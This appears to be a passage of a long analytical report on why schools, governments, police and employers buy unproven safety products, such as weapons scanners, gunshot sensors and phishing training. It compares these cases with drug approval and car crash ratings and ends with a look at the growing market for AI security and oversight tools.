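A vendor can influence a tender, even though competitive bidding is meant to limit that influence. Emails in Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) show this happening before Louisville's school district awarded its $11.7 million contract. Over two weeks in March 2023, the district's chief of staff and an Evolv sales representative emailed almost daily to prepare a proposal for the school board. The chief of staff even asked Evolv to list the limitations of its own equipment.

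Another Evolv salesperson sent the district links to tenders from Illinois and Tennessee that had been written to suit Evolv's system. Louisville's tender even specified where the indicator lights should be. CTI, which sells a competing scanner, estimated that its product would cost about $3 million over five years, compared with $17 million for Evolv's. CTI's bid got the best score for price but the lowest for matching the tender, and it lost the contract.

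The district said that the process was fair, that CTI had left out required information and that no bidder had appealed. Evolv's scanner also shows where on the body a suspected weapon is, which CTI's does not. A district could reasonably pay more for that, but $14 million is a lot to pay without comparing the two products on site. Evolv gave several demonstrations at a Louisville high school. CTI gave a virtual one in 2022 and asked repeatedly in 2023 to present its product again, without success.

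### What SAFETY Act designation certifies

After board members and parents in Louisville asked for proof that the scanners worked, Evolv's representative sent company blog posts to the district and noted that the product had SAFETY Act designation. ZeroEyes promoted the same anti-terrorism designation in Kansas.

The SAFETY Act is a 2002 federal law that protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology from some lawsuits. If someone sues after a terrorist attack, the seller of a designated product is liable only up to the amount of insurance that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requires it to carry, and can't be made to pay punitive damages. Designation usually lasts five years. A further status, certification, sounds like a stronger mark of quality and gives the seller an additional legal defence.

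DHS does consider whether a product works. The *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists seven criteria, including demonstrated effectiveness and any feasible scientific studies. Two others, the size of the seller's potential liability and whether companies would deploy the product without legal protection, don't measure quality. The seller argues for its product in an application, and Louisville Public Media notes that designation does not mean DHS has independently tested the product.

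Designation is therefore some evidence that a product has a plausible use against terrorism. A principal cannot learn from it how many knives a scanner misses or how many laptops set it off. States that require designation for grants also use it for a purpose Congress did not intend. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic representative in Iowa, raised this objection, saying the designation was meant to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one of them an advantage.

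### Grants, guidelines and success stories

Vendors also help schools find public money. ZeroEyes and similar companies have advertised how districts could pay with federal pandemic relief funds, according to The Intercept. This helps small districts that have nobody to search for grants. But a district that pays only 7% of the price, as Utica did, has much less reason to check whether the product is worth it.

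Trade associations publish guidelines on what good school security includes. The Partner Alliance for Safer Schools, a joint venture of two industry associations, grades security measures in tiers. Defense One's *School-Security Companies Are Thriving in the Era of Mass Shootings* reported in 2018 that, by the alliance's own estimate, the most basic tier would cost about $170,000 per high school and the highest $540,000. An executive at the lock company Allegion said that the tiers encourage districts to start with the basics. The advice is sensible, but the companies behind it profit at every tier. The alliance also campaigned for the STOP School Violence Act, and the bill's sponsor, John Rutherford, credited it and other industry supporters with helping the bill pass quickly.

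Counts of weapons found are a more direct sales argument. Evolv told investors that its scanners stopped an average of 400 guns a day in late 2022. Totals like this may include guns that threatened nobody. When Madera used the scanners at a championship game, the only weapon they detected belonged to a law enforcement officer.

The counts also leave out false alarms. In Dorchester County, Maryland, scanners raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, according to Cera and Koppelman. That is about 270 false alarms for every weapon found.

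### The case for the vendors

Vendors can reply that their products do find guns. Evolv pointed to guns found at schools in Illinois and Kentucky in November 2024. Blad reported that in March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. But an ordinary metal detector might have found these guns too, and EFF says that a typical Evolv contract costs five times as much. The finds therefore support screening students more than they support choosing the more expensive scanner.

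Vendors also have experience that districts lack. A company that has equipped hundreds of schools can advise on where to put a scanner and how many staff it needs, while a district may buy such a system once in a decade. Louisville's spokesperson said that much of the information the board sees about any product comes from vendors. Districts probably can't avoid this entirely.

However, a district can use vendors' knowledge without letting one of them write the requirements. It can question several companies and then ask for results instead of features. For example, it could require a system to find 95 of 100 planted weapons while falsely flagging no more than one student in twenty. Any company could bid on those terms, including one that holds no patent and has customers in only three states.

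## Is reassurance a good enough reason to buy?

A weapons scanner that never finds a gun may still make people feel safer. Symbolic reassurance is the comfort or public credit that a safety measure gives by being visible, apart from any harm it prevents. An official who can't show that a scanner prevents shootings can still defend it for the reassurance it gives. The credit mainly helps officials who want to avoid blame, but the comfort could benefit students.

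An older, harsher term is "security theatre", coined by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has defined it in different ways. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) applies it to security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) uses it for measures that make people feel safer without making them any safer. Nobody knows yet whether AI weapons scanners work, so we can't say whether they are theatre in the second sense. A measure that works, such as a good lock, can also reassure people.

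### Schneier's exception

Schneier had often called security theatre a waste, but made an exception in 2007 after visiting friends in a maternity ward. Each baby wore an ankle tag that set off an alarm if someone carried the baby out of the ward. By Schneier's figures, a baby in the United States had about a 1 in 375,000 chance of being abducted, while 1 in 145 died in infancy. He thought the tags were mainly meant to calm mothers while doctors took their babies away for tests, and that this was a good reason to use them. The mothers' fear was out of proportion to the risk, and a cheap tag made it more realistic.

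He still thought theatre was usually a bad trade. He returned to the criticism in the 2009 essay, arguing that theatre uses up resources that would do more good in investigation and emergency response, and that leaders should reassure people by behaving calmly.

Fear of school shootings seems to fit the exception, since an average school can expect a student homicide about once in 6,000 years. But students are also afraid of other things. YouthTruth's *School Safety, Security, & Emergency Preparedness* (2026) surveyed 198,558 students. Among those in secondary school, 12% had seen a weapon at school. Only half felt safe in the bathrooms and a quarter on the school bus, compared with 67% in class. A student who expects to be hit in the bathroom may be judging the risk correctly, and a scanner at the front door won't change that risk. If the scanner made that student feel safe, the student's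 judgment of the risk would become less accurate.

### Parents and students want different things

Parents often press for security equipment that students then have to walk through every morning. In *Perceived effectiveness and intrusiveness of school security countermeasures*, Byrd, Kapadia and John (2025) compared the views of parents, students and school staff. They recruited 1,105 people through Prolific, an online survey panel, with roughly 370 in each group. The "students" were adults who had attended an American high school in the past four years. Each participant answered about one school, saying which security measures it had, which they wanted, which they thought effective and which made them uncomfortable.

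More than 80% of each group found door locks, cameras and threat assessment programmes effective and comfortable. Most people also thought well of metal detectors, but 56–68% of each group had none at their school and didn't want any.

Parents, recent students and staff disagreed about emergency drills for students, which 84% of parents found effective and comfortable, compared with 36% of recent students and 21% of staff. About two-thirds of recent students felt that bag inspections and clear-bag rules invaded their privacy, a significantly higher share than among parents or staff. Parents were also keener than the others to add guards and armed staff. Some of these gaps may be due to the schools each group described, because the recent students all described high schools, while many parents described small schools attended by their youngest child.

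In a survey of recent students, parents and school staff, people who wanted more security measures felt less safe. For recent students, each additional measure they wanted was associated with about 41% lower odds of feeling safe, and the pattern was similar for parents and staff. But people did not feel safer when their school had more measures they were satisfied with. People who feel unsafe seem to ask for more security, but we can't tell from the survey whether getting it would make them feel safer.

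Vendors have more encouraging numbers. *US Survey Respondents Indicate Desire for Additional Gun Detection* (Sutherland, 2025) reports a poll involving Eagle Eye Networks, a video-surveillance company. In the poll, 86% of parents said they would feel more confident sending their children to a school with gun detection. The parents were predicting their own feelings, and their answers don't show how the children would feel.

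### Does visible security calm students?

Most studies find that students feel less safe in schools with metal detectors or many cameras. *Feeling Unsafe at School and Associated Mental Health Difficulties* (Mori, Tiiri and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 papers and generally found this pattern, although students tended to feel safer where there was a security officer. *Students and Perceived School Safety*, which used a national survey of adolescents, found that students felt less safe with metal detectors and with a larger number of visible security measures.

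Schreck and Miller, in *Sources of Fear of Crime at School*, consider whether conspicuous security frightens students because they take it as a sign of disorder, much as they would graffiti. But dangerous schools also buy more security, so the danger itself may explain the fear. Of the 43 papers that Mori and colleagues reviewed, 40 surveyed students only once, which makes it hard to tell whether the fear came before the security. Wilder Research's *ISD 287's Metal Detectors* (2021) describes two studies in which metal detectors were associated with more fear even among students who had experienced similar violence.

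Other studies had different results. Connell found in *Fear of Crime at School* that students who knew of more security measures at their school were more likely to feel safe. Viano cites a 2016 review as finding that extra security often made students feel less safe, while Wilder Research quotes the same review's statement that the evidence was "currently insufficient" for conclusions about effectiveness.

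Bhatt and Davis found that fewer Miami students skipped school out of fear after random searches began, and this finding deserves more weight than most of these results. The students also reported carrying fewer weapons, though, so they may have felt safer because school had become safer. That would be a good reason to search students, but it isn't evidence that a useless detector would comfort them.

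Students who have lived through an attack may also react differently from other students. Education Week reported that the Apalachee students who testified to Georgia legislators said the detection systems installed after the shooting made them feel safe coming to school. Their testimony should count for a lot at Apalachee, but it is weaker evidence about schools that have not had a shooting. Students who felt more anxious because of the systems may also not have come to testify.

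Evolv Technology advertises that about 57% of students in one school district agreed they felt safer with weapons detection. The company doesn't say how many felt less safe. It also advertises that 92.2% felt "neutral or positive", a figure that combines students who liked the system with students who didn't care.

Race may affect whether security measures reassure students, but the findings conflict. *Surveillance or Safekeeping* (2018) combined trained observers' records of security at 98 Maryland schools with a survey of 54,350 students. Students felt less safe where there were more indoor cameras, but Black students responded to cameras more favourably than white students did. Security Magazine suggests that Black students may value cameras for documenting events. In a thesis using national data, Siegal found no overall link between security measures and feeling safe, but Black boys felt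 less safe with any type of measure than with none.

A district therefore can't predict from its students' race how they will feel about a new camera. It has good reason to ask them, because Black students already worry more about their safety at school. In YouthTruth's survey, 26% of Black students often worried about it, compared with 14% of white students.

### Why fear counts

A student's fear can do harm even if it is exaggerated. *Too Scared to Learn* (Lacoe, 2020), which used annual surveys of more than 340,000 New York City middle-school students, found that those who felt unsafe in class had lower test scores. Sparks (2016) reports that, in the same research, 15% of students who felt unsafe said they stayed home "most or all of the time", compared with 3% of those who felt safe.

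Bullying could explain part of this, since a bullied student may feel unsafe, miss school and do badly in tests. But Mori and colleagues describe a large study that followed students over time, whose results suggest that feeling unsafe lowers attainment rather than the reverse. Siegal found no link between feeling safe and achievement, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Students who feel unsafe are also more likely to show depressive symptoms and suicidal behaviour, though the fear may not be the cause.

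If a scanner did calm students, reassurance could be a better argument for it than prevention. At an average school, the expected value of the lives saved by a scanner that costs $5,500 a year, including staff, may be only about $420 a year. But in a school of 1,000 students, reassurance worth about $5 per student a year would cover the rest of the cost.

About 190 of those students would often worry about their safety if the school matched YouthTruth's average for secondary students. If the scanner relieved 19 of them, the remaining cost would be about $270 per student relieved, which many parents would gladly pay. But if it made 19 other students equally anxious, the school would have spent the money without reducing fear overall. The argument from learning and attendance is sound only if the product reduces students' fear, and the evidence for that is weak.

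### What reassurance can cost

Money spent on reassurance is not available for other services, such as counselling. Researchers have partly measured this trade-off. Byrd and colleagues cite a 2011 study by DeAngelis and colleagues, in which urban districts spent considerably more on physical security than rural ones, often at the expense of students' mental health services. In Los Angeles, ACLU SoCal, which was campaigning against metal detector searches, estimated that they took 24,000 hours of teaching time a year and cost $1.12 million in staffing. Any careful account of a search policy should include both lost teaching time and staffing costs.

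A grant that pays only for equipment takes no money from counselling, although the equipment will still need staff. The alternatives also need evidence that they work. The Learning Policy Institute notes that students who came forward about a threat were more likely to have a trusting relationship with an adult at school. This is a good reason to invest in such relationships, but it doesn't show how many attacks another counsellor would prevent. Researchers can test such programmes directly. *Comprehensive approaches to addressing mental health needs and enhancing school security* (Eisman, Heinze and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to randomly assign 20 Michigan elementary schools to either usual practice or a programme that included mental health training and changes to the school environment.

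Reassured staff may also become less careful. A teacher who trusts the scanner might prop open a side door or take less notice of a worrying remark. After the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, an investigation commissioned by the district concluded that the school's emergency alert system "may have provided a false sense of assurance", ABC News reported. The effect is plausible, but the investigators raised it only as a possibility at one school and did not measure it. A district could measure it by counting propped-open doors before and after it installs a scanner.

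False comfort can also last while the real threat grows. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) describes a conference where someone in Schneier's audience made this point.

People may lose trust when a product fails, but the evidence comes from individual cases that don't all agree. When Utica's high school replaced Evolv's system with metal detectors and bag scanners, lines got slower, but administrators were more confident that the new equipment would find knives, according to Education Week. Their trust seems to have moved to another product rather than disappeared. Trust also survived at the suburban high schools where students and staff wanted to keep flawed technology.

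Security measures may also damage trust even when they work. Wilder Research cites a study in which metal detectors were associated with poorer relationships between students and teachers, although students also thought the school's rules were fairer and more consistent. Students searched in Los Angeles told ACLU SoCal that they felt like criminal suspects. If students trust adults less, they may be less willing to report a classmate's threat, and the school could miss a warning that a scanner couldn't provide.

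### When comfort is enough, and what to say about it

Reassurance can justify a cheap product that calms people whose fear exceeds the risk, as long as it doesn't make others more afraid or less careful. Classroom locks probably qualify, since people like them, they cost little and there is some evidence that they work. A scanner might qualify at a high school recovering from a shooting, if the students want it. A scanner is a poor choice for a calm elementary school whose parents are frightened by the news, because staff would have to run it every morning to reassure people who aren't in the building. The principal could first try telling parents how small the risk is and what the school already does about it.

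A district can test reassurance much more easily than prevention because fear is common. If it buys the product for randomly chosen schools first, it can ask students at schools with and without the product the same questions. To detect a drop from 19% to 14% in the share of students who often worry, it would need about 860 students in each group, or somewhat more because students at the same school tend to give similar answers. If students feel no better after a year, the district no longer has this reason to renew the contract.

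The district should also tell the public that it is buying the scanner partly for comfort. It could say that nobody knows whether the scanner prevents shootings and that it misses some knives. It could also announce the full cost, including staff, and when it will ask students whether the scanner helps. Glaskowsky calls security theatre "a kind of fraud", and that charge is much weaker when buyers are open about what they know.

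Honesty about a scanner's limits doesn't always destroy the comfort that officials have paid for, though they may fear it will. In the 2026 survey that Vilcarino reported, one respondent wrote that their district's weapons detectors "only detect guns, not knives", and still felt "somewhat safer". One comment proves little, but a district could easily find out whether others feel the same by describing the scanner's limits to students before asking how safe it makes them feel.

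## Do other institutions buy this way, and what has made them ask for proof?

Like schools, Iraq's government, American airport security, city police and large employers have all paid for safety measures that nobody had shown to work, and many kept paying after bad results came out. These four cases are well documented because somebody had reason to investigate, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Medicines and cars are a useful comparison because their makers once faced little demand for proof and now face a lot.

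### A bomb detector that could not detect bombs

During the car bombings that followed the 2003 invasion, Iraq's government bought more than 7,000 handheld devices called the ADE 651, according to The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015). The British seller, James McCormick, said they could find explosives, and elephants and 100-dollar bills if the user inserted the right card. Machine Design's *"Inventor" of Fake Bomb Detector Headed to Jail, Finally* (2014) reports that he told Iraqi officials the devices worked on the same principles as dowsing.

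StrategyPage (2013), a military news site, estimates that Iraq paid $85 million. *R v McCormick*, a post on the legal blog View from LL2, cites the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, who put the total at $122 million and said that up to $92 million of it went back to Iraqi officials as bribes.

Bribes largely explain the purchase, which makes this case different from the others. They don't explain why police at checkpoints, who presumably got none of the money, kept using the device. One likely reason is that nearly every car they check is harmless, so even a useless detector seldom seems to fail.

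As with school scanners, a test with planted threats would have been easy. Someone could have hidden explosives in one of ten cars, asked an operator to find them, and repeated this twenty times. Guessing would find the right car about twice. Motherboard's *Iraq's Most Popular Bomb Detection Device Is Useless* reports that in 2008 James Randi, a well-known critic of paranormal claims, offered McCormick's company $1 million if the device passed a scientific test, and nobody from the company accepted.

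Iraqi police were still using the device in 2010, months after British authorities had warned the government that it did not work. They were still using it in May 2013, when a London judge sent McCormick to prison for ten years (UPI's *Iraq* (2013)). Pike writes in *The ADE 651 bomb detector* that Iraq fully withdrew it only after a 2016 bombing in Baghdad killed hundreds of people, which would be about six years after the British warning.

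### Behaviour detection at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States, trained officers to look for signs of stress, fear or deception and to send suspicious passengers for extra screening. The programme relied on people rather than equipment, but TSA paid for it in much the same way. TSA began testing it in October 2003, according to *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. TSA began deploying the programme in fiscal year 2007 and had spent about $900 million on it by late 2013.

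GAO concluded in 2010 that TSA had deployed its behaviour detection programme without validating the science behind it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (Techdirt) quotes an accuracy rate of 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

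In the government's own 2011 study, the officers found high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, more often than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have checked them less carefully. Airports also joined the study at different times, so the two groups of passengers may not have been comparable. The method could still have had some value, since most people in experiments on lying have less to hide than a terrorist does, but TSA had no good evidence that it did.

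The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until TSA produced evidence. TSA eventually cited 178 sources for a shortened list of 36 behaviours. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of them were news articles, opinion pieces, industry presentations or similar material. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence, and they covered eight of the behaviours.

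TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017, seven years after GAO's first report, and moved about 2,660 screeners to ordinary checkpoints. Officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the cuts. The agency knew how to collect evidence of effectiveness, since GAO noted in another report that TSA had such data for its checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives-detecting dogs.

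### Gunshot detection in cities

City police also buy gunshot sensors, which they install outdoors across whole neighbourhoods. Cities have far more shootings than schools, so researchers have been able to measure the sensors' effects.

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for the best-known system, ShotSpotter, in 2018 and extended it in December 2020, well before it expired. Eight months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) reported that police had found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of 50,176 responses to alerts, or 9.1%. Excluding the more than 8,000 responses with no recorded outcome raises the figure to 10.9%. Some of the other alerts were probably real gunshots that left no trace, so the share of alerts without evidence is not a false-alarm rate.

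*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had sensors with similar areas that didn't. Officers stopped closer to the scene after an alert than after a phone call. They also covered the last 500 metres to reports of shots fired about two minutes faster in Kansas City, but only ten seconds faster in Chicago. Police in Chicago were more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting. But the sensors neither reduced crime meaningfully nor helped police solve more shootings.

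Other studies have found mixed results. Piza and colleagues cite a Cincinnati study in which gun assaults fell by 46% relative to comparison areas. They also describe an experiment in Philadelphia that put sensors at 17 of 34 camera sites, chosen partly at random. Police responses to gunshots rose by 259% around the sensors, with no significant increase in confirmed shootings. In Detroit, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* estimated that violent crime fell by 6.5%, though the result was statistically weak. Gunshot-related calls there more than quadrupled. The sensors clearly create work for the police, but it is doubtful whether they reduce crime.

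Faster help for victims could justify the cost even if crime stays the same. Piza and colleagues also describe a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, in which police and ambulances arrived sooner after an alert than after an emergency call. Death rates did not differ significantly, but a study of that size could miss a modest benefit.

Cities have responded differently to this evidence. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024, three years after the inspector general's report. In 2025, homicides fell about 29% citywide and about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had lost their sensors, according to WTTW News' *80% of Chicago Voters Say State Lawmakers Should Tax Millionaires* (2026). The similar drops suggest other causes were at work, but there is no sign that removing the sensors led to more killings.

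Even so, more than 72% of Chicago voters voted to bring back gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum in November 2026. The mayor had already announced a trial of a new system in six police districts. The interim police chief told the city council that he did not know which company's product the city would test or how anyone would judge whether it worked. Two weeks after the referendum, the council gave the city's purchasing chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

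Detroit voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its $2.1 million ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Phoenix voted in December to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system. Police there credit it with cutting response times from 18 minutes to 12 (Buchanan, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026), but a commander admitted that too many things had changed to say how much it had reduced crime.

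New York had spent over $45 million on ShotSpotter when the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* concluded that police data did not support renewing the contract. The comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* also reports that the contract had no penalty for false alerts. Without one, a vendor has good reason to report sounds that may only be fireworks, because it can lose the customer by missing a shooting.

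### Anti-phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This training is a multibillion-dollar industry.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, employees who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, only an error page. The trained employees' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Staff who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

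This is a small gain, because an attacker may need only one click. Suppose 50 people receive an email that would fool 10% of untrained staff, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 99.5% without training and 98.7% with it.

More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, which probably explains much of the result. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who got one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although employees who finished a non-interactive lesson showed no similar advantage. Better lessons might therefore work if employers could get people to complete them.

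Earlier studies had also cast doubt on phishing training. Caputo and colleagues found no significant benefit in a smaller randomised trial in 2014. Lain and colleagues later followed 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months and found that training made them slightly more likely to click on phishing emails. Employers kept buying it partly because regulators and insurers expect it. The US health department recommends monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organisations, and cyber insurance often requires phishing training, according to SC World.

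Clicks are common and easy to count, so any large employer could run a trial like San Diego's by leaving some staff untrained, but few do. Without a control group, the figures are easy to misread because some fake emails are much more convincing than others. Those in the San Diego trial fooled anywhere from 2% to 31% of recipients. A security manager who sends a hard-to-spot email in January and an obvious one in December will see far fewer clicks, even if the training had no effect.

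### How medicines came to need proof

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had tried to tighten the law, with little success. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she doubted that it was safe. That October, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to show that new medicines worked.

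The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The company pays for the trials, which usually compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. It then sends the results to the FDA, whose scientists check the methods and data. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The approved label lists its uses, so a doctor who has treated only a dozen patients with the drug doesn't have to guess from their recoveries whether it works.

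A drug company that pays for its own trials has a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by its client. The FDA limits the damage by setting the standard for the trials, examining the data and rejecting drugs that fall short. This works reasonably well, though a company can still choose a comparison that favors its drug or test the patients most likely to benefit.

The amendments also applied to medicines that the FDA had cleared for safety since 1938. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing the ineffective ones for years, presumably because they believed the products helped. This is a good reason to distrust satisfied customers' opinions of any credence good. The review took about two decades, and many of the ineffective products stayed on sale for much of that time.

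Proving that a drug works also costs money, and patients have to wait for the results. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, without making them noticeably better. Others replied that the decline had begun before 1962, and the size of the effect is still disputed.

### How crash ratings changed cars

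American cars have to meet minimum safety standards, but buyers can't tell from that which car is safest. In the late 1970s the federal road-safety agency began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, faster than the legal test required, and publishing the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, added its own crash ratings in 1995.

Insurers pay for the institute's tests because they also pay for injuries and wrecked cars. The institute generally buys cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. It crashes each car with instrumented dummies inside, rates it from "good" to "poor", and publishes the rating along with film of the crash. It can't stop a car from being sold, but a manufacturer with a poor rating may lose customers to a rival with a good one. The manufacturer can win them back by redesigning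 the car.

In 2012 the institute introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Three of the first 11 luxury cars tested rated "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers strengthened their designs, and many later models passed. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a "good" rating. Several manufacturers had apparently improved the side the institute tested. The institute then began rating the passenger side too.

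Cars with better ratings also protect drivers better in real crashes. The institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Safer drivers may choose safer cars, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The United States has tens of thousands of road deaths a year, which is enough data to check whether test results predict deaths on the road.

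### What separates the two groups

| Case | Independent results published | Buyers could compare rivals on the same test | What a bad result led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb detector | After Iraq had bought it | No | Years of continued use, then prison for the seller |
| Behaviour detection | After national deployment | No | Congress withheld money |
| Gunshot detection | After many cities had bought it | Rarely | Some cancellations, many renewals |
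| Anti-phishing training | After it had become standard | Rarely | Little so far |
| Medicines since 1962 | Before sale | Sometimes | No approval, so no sales |
| Cars | Around the time a model goes on sale | Yes | Lost sales and redesigns |

Six hand-picked cases can't establish which condition matters most, especially as medicines and cars meet several at once. They do suggest that publishing an independent test isn't enough. GAO, the city watchdogs and the San Diego researchers all published unfavourable results, and most buyers carried on because a bad result had few consequences for them. Bad results matter more for drugs and cars, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market and car buyers can buy from another manufacturer.

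It also matters whether a product is tested before or after it is in use. When a drug fails a trial before approval, the company loses its investment, but no doctor has to stop prescribing it. By the time GAO reported on behaviour detection, TSA had thousands of officers whose jobs depended on it.

Car buyers can also respond to a bad rating by choosing a different car. A police chief who gives up gunshot detection has no obviously better way to hear gunfire, and voters may see the decision as doing nothing, which seems to be how many in Chicago saw it. Ratings that compare several products show buyers the alternatives and give the makers of the better products a reason to welcome the test.

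Visible outcomes matter less than one might expect in getting buyers to ask for proof. A doctor with a few patients or a driver who never crashes can't tell whether the product works, so regulators and insurers paid for or required comparisons that no single buyer could make. Employers can easily count clicks, but they mostly don't use the counts to find out whether the training works.

Insurers might change that, since they pay when a phishing attack succeeds. Many now ask whether a company trains its staff, which is easy to check but is weak evidence of how likely employees are to click. If an insurer sent the same fake emails to every client and based premiums on the results, employers would have a reason to pay only for training that works.

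## Who buys AI oversight tools, and why?

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises both buyers and sellers of technology, forecast in August that companies would spend about $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is more than the usual estimate for all school security in the United States. There is good evidence of how fast this market is growing but much weaker evidence of why, because most of the explanations come from companies that profit from the growth.

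### How big is the market?

Gartner divides the spending as follows, in millions of dollars. The descriptions are approximate.

| Segment | Typical product | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Guardrails and tests for AI applications a company builds | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | Software that limits which AI tools employees use, and how | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | Inventories of AI systems, risk records and proof of compliance | 275 | 462 |
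| AI gateways | Checkpoints that a company's AI traffic passes through | 251 | 429 |
| Other | Not described in the public forecast | 1,368 | 2,292 |

Nearly half of the total is listed as "other", so the forecast doesn't show how much companies spend on guardrails and monitors. It covers software, so it probably leaves out AI audits. It also can't include much of what AI developers build for themselves, such as the monitor OpenAI runs on its coding agents.

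The figure for governance platforms is especially uncertain. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on them at $492 million. It also forecast that spending would pass $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year. In August, Gartner's figure for 2026 was 44% lower, and it forecast growth of 68% for 2027 alone.

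Gartner explained neither change. It may have narrowed its definition of governance platforms. In February it said these platforms also enforce a company's policies while an AI system runs, but the August forecast has separate segments for gateways and usage control, which do some of that enforcement. Or Gartner may have decided that its first estimate was too high.

Sales figures from individual companies are firmer. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, has reached $170 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) from its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, according to *Palo Alto Networks erreicht mit Prisma AIRS schon 170 Mio. USD* (2026). That is less than 2% of the $9.73 billion in recurring revenue that the company reports for its newer security products as a whole, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue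 $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026).

### The buyers

HiddenLayer, an American start-up that protects AI models and agents, sells mainly to financial firms and large technology companies. Its recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars, and over 90% of the growth came from new customers (定焦One (2026), in *管住AI，成了一门新生意*). Financial and technology companies like these use a lot of AI and hold data that would harm them if it leaked.

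Demand is much weaker in China. Liu Yan, who founded an AI security start-up there, told 定焦One that many companies have not yet started using AI in their business, let alone budgeted for its security. A company has little to oversee until it gives an AI system access to its files and databases.

Many American and European companies are already testing or using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters said their organisation was testing, introducing or already using agents, but only 13% strongly agreed that it had the right structures to govern them.

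Some companies don't know how many AI agents they have. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, found 50 agents running on Anthropic's Claude at one customer and 1,500 a few weeks later (Willing, 2026, *CrowdStrike, Okta Warn AI Is Turning Cybersecurity Into an Enterprise Imperative*). Okta chose the example, but it fits a report in the trade publication CRN that many businesses still struggle with the routine problem of seeing which AI tools their employees use (Alspach, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*).

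A buyer can easily check an inventory tool, unlike protection against rare failures. For example, the buyer can set up ten unapproved agents and see how many the tool finds.

### Who sells the tools

Start-ups compete with established security companies, cloud providers and the AI developers themselves. Developers build safeguards into their own models, but Liu argues that these protect only those models, so a company that uses several needs other protection. An engineer who builds agents told 定焦One that developers are also careful about adding restrictions, since each one can make the model worse at other tasks. Start-ups can design a product around the new problems but have to find buyers, while security companies already have the customers and a share of their budgets.

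Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) lists 83 tools for securing agents. Sixteen are guardrails, including four that cloud providers sell as services. The site offers to feature vendors, so its selection may be uneven, but it links to a source for each of the 23 acquisitions it records. Fourteen of those date from 2026. Zeltser, who catalogued a wider range of products, found that other companies had absorbed more than one in ten.

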